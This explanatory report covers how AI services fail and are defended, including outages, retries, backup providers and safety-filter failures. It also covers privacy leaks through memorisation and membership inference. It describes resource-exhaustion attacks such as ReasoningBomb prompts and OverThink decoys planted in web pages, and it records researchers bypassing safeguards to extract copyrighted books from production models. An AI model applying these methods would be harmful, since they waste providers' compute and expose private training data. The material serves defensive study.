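- Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) counts the hours in which OpenAI had any incident open, however minor. In July 2026 that was 448 of 744 hours, or 60%. OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT, over 90 days that included July, came to under eight hours.

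Differences this large make it unreliable to rank providers by figures from different sources, and providers may calculate even their official figures differently. A bank can get a more useful number from its own records, such as the share of its requests that received a complete answer within ten seconds. Runtime mentions that OpenAI has introduced a dashboard where customers can follow uptime and disruptions without waiting for the company to tell them.

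### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, Pacific time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Errors on Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 13:26–16:16 | Errors on Anthropic's larger models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 |
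| About 13:30–17:00 | Grok down |
| 14:43–15:17 | A routing error keeps some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident resolved |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that each company gave a different explanation. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed the routing error. OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It didn't name the partners or say what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

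Anthropic's main outage began within minutes of Grok's, and the two may well have shared a cause. In May, Anthropic had signed a deal for all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. But the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic also runs its models on other companies' machines, and the errors on Sonnet 5 had started and ended before Grok failed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI data centres, lists Anthropic as the user of the site. If Grok no longer runs there, a fault confined to Colossus 1 would not explain both outages.

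There is less reason to include OpenAI, because its trouble began more than an hour later and it blamed a routing error of its own. Some people on X suggested that users shut out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but nobody has produced evidence that extra traffic caused the routing error. Much early coverage blamed Azure's East US region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's official history for the day. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* adds that Amazon and Google reported no downtime on their clouds either, and that the internet company Cloudflare denied any significant disruption.

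ChatGPT's failure may also have coincided with the others by chance. OpenAI listed 55 incidents in July and August, or about 0.9 a day. At that rate, the chance that one would begin during Claude's main outage of nearly three hours is about 10%. Many of the 55 were probably smaller than the one on 3 September, so the chance of an overlap with an incident that large is lower. Even so, if the Memphis outage took down both Claude and Grok, coincidence is enough to explain why ChatGPT failed the same morning.

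Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and the providers' statements don't give one. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, companies can't assess how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely another outage is. A bank that had kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have had neither that morning, and could hardly have predicted this from the providers' status pages.

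### Where outages come from

*Scarce computing capacity* leaves a service with few spare machines when demand jumps or hardware fails. Venkat Venkataramani of OpenAI told Runtime that the biggest challenge is the speed of growth. Graphics processors make this harder because they have less built-in redundancy than ordinary processors. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, added that engineers can't simply spread work across more of them because the chips sit in large, custom-built groups. In 2025, a capacity shortage at Sora, OpenAI's video generator, took 22 days to resolve fully.

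Anthropic rented the Memphis centre to meet surging demand and expected the extra capacity to let it raise customers' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Those limits ration access to a crowded service, keeping it running by turning some requests away, so a shortage may not show up in the uptime figure.

Users' complaints point to growth as well. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes data from Downdetector, a site where people report outages. Across four AI apps, the number of days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, while ChatGPT, with far more users, accounted for only two. Claude's clustered around surges in demand and releases of new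 models. The measure may exaggerate Claude's decline, because Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025. If the median covers the whole period, it is low, and ordinary problems in 2026 could easily draw more than ten times as many reports.

*Faulty changes* can stop a service even when all its machines are working. On 12 June 2025 an automated update damaged Google Cloud's quota system, which checks how much each customer may use. The update spread worldwide and disrupted 76 services for three hours. Nordic APIs notes that computing, storage and networks were all working, but requests could not get past the quota check.

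*Login and routing layers* stand between users and the model, so a fault in them can cut users off even when the model is working. On 24 August 2026, faults at Anthropic twice disrupted logins to claude.ai, for six minutes and then for eight. A bank's software normally identifies itself to an API with a secret key, so it may avoid a fault that affects only people logging in, but the same incident can also affect the API. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026), a notice from 11 November, first listed problems with logins and several ChatGPT features, then within minutes added errors in creating conversations through the API.

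*Outside suppliers* can cause an outage even when the provider has made no mistake. Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and filters out unwanted automated visits. On 18 November 2025, a bug in how it generated a file for that filter took down its network and thousands of websites, including parts of OpenAI's service and of X. Downdetector, which people often use to check whether others are having the same problem, also failed.

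Suppliers add up. If the bank's assistant needs five services to work, each with 99.9% availability and failing independently, its own availability is at most

0.999⁵ = 99.5%

which is nearly 11 lost hours in 90 days, compared with about two for each service alone. Nor does running in several places always help. The software company Atlassian had spread its products over several of Amazon's cloud regions. When one region failed in October 2025, two of those products still ran poorly for 22 hours, because services in different regions depended on one another.

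### Service that ends by decision

A provider can also withdraw service deliberately. Developers retire old models, and requests for a retired model fail even though every server is running and the provider's uptime doesn't change. A bank that pinned its assistant to that model loses access permanently and has to move to a successor it hasn't tested. To show again that serious failures occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, it has to check about 3,000 conversations, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. The bank can do this as planned maintenance if it has enough notice, but if the notice goes to an employee who has left, the assistant stops working when the model is retired.

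Account suspensions usually come with less warning. A provider may block a customer over an unpaid bill or suspected misuse, and may do so by mistake. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits, and had refused their requests to the API and other products. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) reproduces the notice but gives no duration. The service was completely unavailable to those organisations, but other customers could use it as usual.

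A supplier's decision could disrupt an AI service for all its users at once. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI does things that harm humanity. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude shares that risk, because its assistant could become slow or unavailable if the compute were withdrawn.

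## What keeps an AI service running through faults, overload and attack?

Suppliers rarely withdraw computing power on purpose. Hardware failures and sudden surges in demand are much more common, and both are harder to handle for a language model than for an ordinary website. A website does about the same work for each page, but a bank's assistant may get a one-line question about opening hours and then 30 pages of letters about a dead customer's estate. The server has to process the whole prompt before it produces the first word of an answer, without knowing how long the answer will be.

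Memory is often the tightest limit. While a GPU produces an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of this store, the *KV cache*, in bytes is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The heads are the parts of a layer that compare each token with earlier ones, and the 2 counts the two sets of numbers the GPU stores, called keys and values. For OPT-6.7B, an older open model, *Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (2026) puts the cache at about 1 GB for a 2,048-token conversation. At 100,000 tokens, a model with 7 billion weights can need 50 GB for the cache and 14 GB for the weights, according to *PackKV* (2025). An 80 GB GPU could hold only one such conversation.

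Newer designs store less per token, but the cache still grows until the answer ends. A server can therefore accept twenty conversations that fit easily in memory, then run out of space a minute later and have to pause some of them. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) reports that existing systems leave a large share of requests stalled for minutes when answers are long.

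### What the provider can do

The simplest protection is spare capacity, but demand comes in bursts. *TokenScale* (2025) modelled services with up to four times the capacity needed for average traffic, and concludes that extra machines help but do not solve the problem on their own.

Providers also run *replicas*, which are copies of the model on separate machines, ideally at separate sites. Alibaba's model service has roughly 10,000 GPUs in dozens of regions and zones, according to *ServeGen* (2025). The distance between sites affects which events replicas protect against. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the mains supply to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London and disrupted services for about six hours, with HSBC and Lloyds among the customers affected (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). A replica in another London zone protects against that kind of fault,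 but it might not protect against an event like the drone strikes of March 2026, which damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Some customers can use replicas all over the world, but a bank that has to keep its records in one country can't use replicas abroad for those records.

Providers use *health checks* to decide where to send requests. Software sends each server a small test request every few seconds and moves traffic away from any server that fails the test. This works only if the other servers have spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the remaining nine run at 89%. After a second failure, eight servers run at 100%, and after a third, seven servers have 14% more work than they can do.

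Moving traffic away from a failed server can spread the fault. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, went down for more than a day. An update in July had introduced a bug that made its gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) found that three ordinary conditions had together triggered the bug: maintenance, Teams traffic that had shifted to the same servers, and the North American peak. Whenever a server froze, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then froze too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours, and that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Load tests had missed the bug because they were run mostly on weaker machines, where it was milder.

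A provider can keep its remaining servers working by turning some requests away. With *admission control*, it checks each request and refuses it if the customer has exceeded a rate limit or the servers are full. Accepted requests wait in a queue, which smooths out short bursts. The queue needs a limit too, because if a server completes three requests a second and 300 are waiting, a new request waits 100 seconds, and many customers will have left by then.

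The provider can also use *priority tiers*, so that a customer in a live chat goes ahead of an overnight job that summarises complaints. If there is still too much work, the provider has to drop some, which engineers call *load shedding*. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) tested a policy that rejects the longest requests first. In 20 runs, it rejected no short requests, and most of the requests it rejected were among the longest. Another policy postponed large numbers of requests instead of rejecting any, and the amount of useful work completed fell sharply.

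Favouring short requests disadvantages people with complicated problems. At a bank, for example, the long prompts might be letters about a dead customer's estate. *Cascade* (2026) tested this approach with a large Llama model. The share of short prompts that met their time target rose from 62.8% to 83.4%, but the share for very long prompts fell from 34.2% to 16.3%.

### Timeouts and retries

The bank's own software needs a *timeout*, a limit on how long it waits for the model. After a timeout it can try again, which often works if the fault was brief. But if the server is overloaded, retries add to the load.

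Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured how much harm retries can do. They ran an open model on one GPU and sent it requests at 60% of its capacity, except for a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Their client software gave up on a request after two minutes and sent it again, up to three times. Without retries, service returned to normal eight to nine minutes after the burst. With retries, no request sent in the twelve minutes after the burst got an answer, because each request led to four attempts, which raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity.

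One might expect the server to recover if it stopped working on requests that clients had abandoned. Zhang and Wang tried this on three models, and only 12–38% of the later requests got an answer. Each retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so the server typically started on it less than half a second before the client gave up again. Other measures did restore service:

| Measure | Did service recover? | Requests from the burst that got an answer |
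|---|---|---|
| Retries without any control | No | 51–53% |
| Refuse most retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts | Yes | 51–54% |
| Limit the server to 100 requests, running or waiting | Yes | 41% |
| Limit the server to 100 requests, take the newest first and drop abandoned ones | Yes | 93–94%, many of them late |
| Connect each retry to the work already under way for that request | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

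The best choice depends on whether a late answer is still useful. A customer in a chat has probably left after five minutes, so the bank could refuse most chat retries. An assistant halfway through a six-step complaint process would do better to wait for the work already under way. The experiment used artificial prompts, one GPU type and one serving program. After a smaller burst of 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries.

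Zhang and Wang also found that the serving program's own counter missed between a third and a half of the prompt tokens it had processed, because it counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. An operator who used that counter to decide when to add machines would underestimate the load just when more machines were needed.

The usual advice is to retry with growing random delays. The bank's software might wait a random time of up to one second before the first retry, up to two before the second and up to four before the third. The randomness keeps thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment, and the growing delays give the server time to catch up. But the delays don't reduce the number of attempts, so if every request fails four times, the load still reaches 240%. The bank therefore also has to limit the total number of retries.

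Retries are riskier when the assistant pays out money. If the reply gets lost after a refund has gone through, a second attempt may pay it again. To prevent this, each refund can carry an identifier that lets the payment system recognize and ignore repeats. The identifier should come from the disputed charge, because if the model made up a new one on each attempt, the payment system would treat the repeat as a new refund.

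A *circuit breaker* stops the retries altogether. For example, if half of all requests in the last minute have failed, the bank's software stops calling the provider for 30 seconds, then sends one trial request and resumes if it succeeds. Meanwhile, the bank can use stored answers to common questions about opening hours or fees. It should delete these answers whenever a fee changes and never store any that contain a customer's data, because shared caches can leak.

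### The arithmetic of a second provider

Stored answers can't resolve a dispute, so the bank might pay for a second provider. Say each provider is down 0.5% of the time. Ninety days have 129,600 minutes, so each provider loses 648 of them, or nearly 11 hours. If the outages are independent, both providers are down together for

0.005 × 0.005 × 129,600 ≈ 3 minutes

But suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a network company that both use. Both are then down for that reason 0.05% of the time, and each is down separately for another 0.45%:

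(0.0005 + 0.0045 × 0.0045) × 129,600 ≈ 67 minutes

| Share of each provider's downtime that is common to both | Both down in 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 67 minutes |
| 50% | 5.4 hours |
| All | 10.8 hours |

At 10%, almost all of the joint downtime comes from the shared cause. If each provider halved the rest of its downtime, the bank would gain only two minutes of uptime. Switching also takes time. If the main provider has ten outages in the 90 days and the bank needs five minutes to notice each one and switch, its customers lose another 50 minutes of service.

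A second model from the same provider is a weaker backup than one from another provider, because a provider's models can fail together. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported errors on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models at the same time. The errors lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

### Dependencies that customers can't see

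The bank has no good way to find out which row of the table applies to it. It knows its own suppliers but usually not its suppliers' suppliers, which can change without notice. Even after an outage, the cause may stay hidden. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* could not rule out a dependency that no public status page covered. Haranas cites an analysis saying that customers and even service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of a six-hour fault in February 2026.

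Some shared dependencies are on the bank's side. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 also broke the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude read Microsoft 365 data, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. If a bank kept its customers' emails there, switching from one model to the other would not have let its assistant read them. The bank can at least list the parts that both versions of its assistant use, such as the email system, the account database and its own network, and run a drill to see what happens when each one fails.

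### Testing the substitute

A backup model needs its own tests, because the bank wrote its system prompt and tool settings around the main one. Given the instruction "refund fees where appropriate", the backup may grant refunds more generously than the main model. The bank therefore has to run its check of about 3,000 conversations again on the backup.

The bank can't rely on outages to supply 3,000 live conversations for the backup. With 2,000 conversations a day and a main provider that is down 0.5% of the time, the backup handles an average of ten a day, so reaching 3,000 would take 300 days. Once the backup has passed tests on past conversations, the bank could send it 5% of normal traffic and reach 3,000 in a month. This would also reveal problems such as an expired password or a rate limit that is too low before an emergency. Runtime notes that many companies already let users switch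 between models in their apps, but a programmer who picks another model can judge the result in a way that a bank customer can't.

A bank that uses a second provider as a backup gives up some confidentiality for availability, because the second provider can also see the bank's customer records. If a big provider fails, many of its other clients will move to the same backup at the same time.

A smaller model on the bank's own servers avoids both problems. It might answer only simple questions, and the bank could deny it access to refunds. The last resort is staff, but there may be too few of them. If 200 customers write in a busy hour and each conversation takes a clerk six minutes, the bank needs 20 clerks. With only five, it could handle urgent cases first and offer everyone else a callback.

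### Attacks that use up computing power

Overload can also be deliberate. The classic *denial-of-service attack* floods a service with requests, but an attacker can do the same damage with fewer requests if each one takes more computation to answer. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues described *sponge examples*, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) places them at the start of a line of research that has since moved on to language models.

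Models that reason at length before answering are particularly exposed to overload, because the length of their reasoning depends on the input. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that set off very long reasoning. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, these prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens per answer, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions did. In their simulation of a shared service, hostile prompts made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and honest users got roughly half as much work done as before. On average, a hostile prompt must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an honest one.

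An attacker doesn't need an account. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that hides irrelevant problems in material a model will read, such as a web page. The model uses tokens on them but still answers the user's question correctly, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports an increase of up to 46 times for this attack and cites another, AutoDoS, that made response times more than 250 times longer. These are the highest figures researchers reported, and a typical attack would probably achieve less.

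An attack like this can be meant to run up the victim's bill. With a flat monthly fee, the provider bears the cost of long reasoning, but a bank that uses an API usually pays per token. At an invented price of £10 per million tokens, an email that takes 2,000 tokens costs 2p to handle. If the attack makes it take 46 times as many tokens, it costs 92p, and 1,000 such emails a day cost £920 instead of £20. A spending limit would cap the loss, but once the bank reached it, the assistant would stop for everybody, which may be what the attacker wanted.

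### Budgets, and who pays for them

Filters that look for suspicious text are a poor defence here. Liu and colleagues report that 98.4% of their prompts got past a strict check of both the prompt and the answer. The resources a prompt uses are harder to hide, so the bank can limit those directly.

An *output cap* limits the number of tokens per request. If honest requests average 1,000 tokens and 10% of all requests are hostile, the attacker can take up to 78% of all tokens under a cap of 32,000, but only 31% under a cap of 4,000. Like the £50 limit on refunds, the cap applies whatever the model does. But a customer who wants 18 months of transactions explained may also need more than 4,000 tokens. The bank should pass such a conversation to staff when it reaches the cap, instead of cutting it off.

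A computing budget for each user stops one person from sending thousands of requests that need a lot of computing. Attackers can get round it by opening many accounts, though this is harder at a bank that checks its customers' identities. Anybody can send an email, so if the bank counted each email against the budget of the customer named in it, a stranger could use up that customer's budget. It would be safer to give all emails from unverified senders one shared budget, separate from logged-in customers' budgets, so that a flood of emails can't stop the chat.

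*Anomaly detection* looks for unusual use, such as a conversation that takes twenty times as many tokens as normal. It also flags legitimate heavy users. If 20 of a day's 2,000 conversations are long for good reasons and two are attacks, an alarm that flags all 22 is wrong about 20 of them. The bank could reasonably slow these conversations down or have a clerk review them, but it shouldn't block the customers automatically.

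### When the safety filter is down

Suppose the bank has a filter that screens incoming emails for hidden instructions and checks the assistant's replies. Such filters often run as separate systems, so they can break down while the assistant works normally. Microsoft, for instance, offers one on its Azure platform that passes each prompt and answer through a set of classification models. If the filter breaks down, the bank can *fail closed*, stopping the service until the filter is back, or *fail open*, continuing without it.

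If the filter is available 99.9% of the time, failing closed takes the service down for about two hours in 90 days. Failing open means that about 180 of the 180,000 conversations in that period run without a filter. That might be an acceptable risk if the filter failed only by accident. But if the assistant fails open, an attacker might be able to disable the filter by flooding it with long messages, then send an email it would have blocked.

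The bank doesn't have to make the same choice for everything the assistant does:

| Task | While the filter is down |
|---|---|
| Opening hours and fees | Continue with stored answers that staff have approved |
| Balances | Show them in the ordinary banking app, without the model |
| Incoming emails | Keep them away from the model; staff read the urgent ones |
| Refunds | Queue them for staff |
| Stolen cards | Offer a button that freezes the card at once |

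Failing closed is right for emails and refunds, because a hostile email can do much more harm than a refund that arrives two hours late. For stolen cards, stopping would be dangerous because a thief can empty an account in two hours, but the bank can freeze a card without a language model. The customer can unfreeze it later if they find it.

The bank should decide these rules in advance and write them into the code, including how many seconds the filter may take to respond before it counts as down. Staff who have to decide during an outage, with hundreds of customers waiting, will be tempted to turn the filter off. Engineers can test the rules by disabling the filter on a copy of the system and checking that refunds stop.

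## Can a model reveal its training data, and what limits this?

While a safety filter is down, a bank can keep incoming emails away from its assistant, but it can't withhold text the model learned from in training, because traces of that text are in the weights. If the bank fine-tunes a model on old customer emails, a stranger might later get a customer's phone number out of the model.

*Memorisation* happens when a model stores specific training examples in a way that lets somebody recover them. It is a side effect of training, which adjusts the weights to make the next token in each example more probable. General patterns of language are enough to predict common phrases, but no pattern predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Each time the number appears, training pushes the weights a little further towards that exact sequence,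 so repeated examples are more likely to be memorised. A larger model has more weights in which to store such details, so storing them reduces its accuracy on other text less.

Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early extraction work recovered hundreds of sequences word for word, some rare and sensitive, and later work found that larger models memorise more and that models memorise repeated text more. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%.

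### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised something. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data they received. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits barely raised this limit.

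*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) mentions an earlier estimate, based on invented facts, that models store about 2 bits per weight. Models reached that figure when they saw each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit per weight when they saw it 100 times, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026).

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can store at most a small fraction of the text word for word. But a random 16-digit number contains only 53 bits, which is the capacity of about 15 weights, and a million such numbers would take up 0.2% of the model's capacity. Limited capacity therefore protects the average page of training text much better than a short secret.

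Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. They could recover all of the training set when it was very small, but when it was large, they recovered training text hardly more often than text the models had never seen, so the successes were probably good guesses.

### Getting text back out

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce a memorised passage. Morris and colleagues don't accept a correct continuation as proof of memorisation, because the model could have guessed it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a correct continuation is good evidence if the model does clearly worse on similar text it can't have seen.

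One extraction test used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. The model got the next ten tokens right for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it had not seen in training. Roughly a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions could therefore be guesses. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the older passages and 0.04% for the newer ones.

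When a model outputs correct bank details, the less predictable they are, the more likely it is that the model memorised them. It may have guessed a sort code, because many customers of a branch share it. But there are 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so a model that gives the right one at the first attempt has almost certainly memorised it.

Models memorise some texts far more than others, which average rates don't show. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from a large book collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books lies in passages that a model reproduces at least once in 100 attempts on average.

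| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

*Harry Potter* is probably so prominent because people have copied and quoted it all over the web. For a little-quoted book like *Sandman Slim*, even a much larger model made almost no difference.

Memorised text can also be impractical to extract. In the 2026 study, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* showed signs of memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The most faintly memorised text would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

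Commercial services have safeguards that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four services in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

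These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. Most attempts with other books yielded 10% or less. All four models are now old, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems 90 days after the team warned the companies.

### Leaks from small fine-tuning sets

Customer records don't circulate on the web the way a famous novel does. A model is more likely to reveal them when a bank fine-tunes it on them, because the training set is small and training usually goes through it several times.

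In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the values that occurred ten times, while Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions. A phone number can easily occur ten times in a bank's email archive. If every reply quotes the whole conversation, a number in the first email appears again in each of the next nine.

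Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between repetition and disclosure. They fine-tuned models on hospital letters, among other documents, for tasks in which the input contained patients' names but the answer didn't need them. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models revealed it.

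Part of the difference may be because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal data, but guessing may explain more of it. In the most generous test, which counted a match with any name in the hospital's dataset, Llama 3.2 1B produced 4,453 different names after fine-tuning, compared with 3,974 before fine-tuning, when it had presumably never seen the letters.

A bank that trains a model on customer emails and staff replies has both kinds of data, because staff often repeat a customer's details in their replies. The bank could at least remove those details from the replies, which are what the model learns to write.

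The method of fine-tuning also matters. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), it led to almost no memorisation by one measure. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, Szep and colleagues used a variant of it, and both teams recovered personal data.

### Was this record in the training set?

*Membership inference* is deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on letters to customers in arrears. Anyone who can show that a person's letter was in the set has learned of the debt, even if the model never reproduces any of it. Membership tests usually rely on models' tendency to give their training text a slightly higher probability than similar new text. Researchers score a test by the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random new one,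 so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known membership inference tests on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). The test compares models that trained on a given record with models that didn't, and the team trained more than 4,000 models for it. The score stayed below 0.7 when models made one pass through a training set of about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio. With a smaller training set, the score for one model reached 0.75 after a single pass. In another experiment, a model's score rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

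A record that a membership test identifies may still be very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 examples that the test rated most likely to be one model's training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. The 71% success rate is also high partly because half of all the examples were training data. If only one in a hundred had been, about 2.4% of the examples rated this highly would have been training data.

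Researchers disagree about what many earlier tests measured. Some studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared older text from the training data with text written after the model's cut-off. A test can do well on such data by recognising recent names and topics, without detecting whether the model was trained on the text. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) cites a position paper titled "Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data".

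Other researchers then matched the two groups of text more closely, and most tests did little better than guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that critics objected to this matching because it deliberately minimises the differences between the groups, which departs from the standard form of membership inference.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched OLMo 2's training text with new text from the same sources, by wording and, where possible, by quality and date. A simple program that used only the words, not the model, scored 0.50 on these sets. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When the team deliberately mismatched the sets, scores shifted by up to 0.42.

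That supports the sceptics, at least about tests on unmatched data. A real attacker may use any clue, including a date, but a clue that works without the model isn't a leak from the model. A bank auditing its own model can avoid the problem by inventing a few thousand customer records, adding a random half to the training set and checking afterwards whether the model treats the two halves differently. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, training must have caused it.

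### A mathematical limit

Such audits can find leaks but can't rule them out. *Differential privacy* does something stronger, because it puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a computation's results. In model training, the result is the finished model, which varies because training is partly random. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

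Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the record has no influence. If ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so any result is at most about 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it, apart from the small allowance δ.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's letter was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, what the attacker learns from a model with ε = 2 can justify raising that estimate to at most 6.9%. For an attacker who starts at 50%, the limit is 88%, so ε = 2 still allows a fair amount of leakage. These limits hold for every method of attack, including those not yet invented.

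The usual way to train a model under such a limit is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

1. The program draws a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example it computes the *gradient*, a list of the changes to the weights that would best improve the model's prediction of that example.
3. It *clips* each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1 and an unusual email has a gradient of length 8, the program divides that gradient by 8.
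4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise large enough to obscure any single one, and adjusts the weights by the average.
5. A *privacy accountant*, a separate calculation, works out the total privacy loss over all steps. Random batches keep the total down, because a given record is missing from most of them. Training has to stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Clipping without noise gives no such proof, and it also worked less well in Noor and colleagues' tests. It raised the number of repetitions needed for the model to reveal half of the planted values from 10 to 50 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2 2B, but the number stayed at 50 for Gemma 3 1B. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, the models revealed none of the values.

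Only 80 of the values occurred 50 times, so for each model this result supports an upper bound of about 3.7% at 95% confidence, and only against the attacks the team tried. Szep and colleagues had more trouble with differential privacy. The technique reduced matches with names in the hospital letters by over 60%, but training was unstable and the models sometimes produced repetitive text.

### VaultGemma and the price of privacy

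In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model that was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise added at each training step doesn't grow with batch size, so larger batches reduce its effect. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each.

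When given the beginnings of roughly a million training samples, the model did not reproduce the rest of any of them, even approximately. Every other Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount of its training data.

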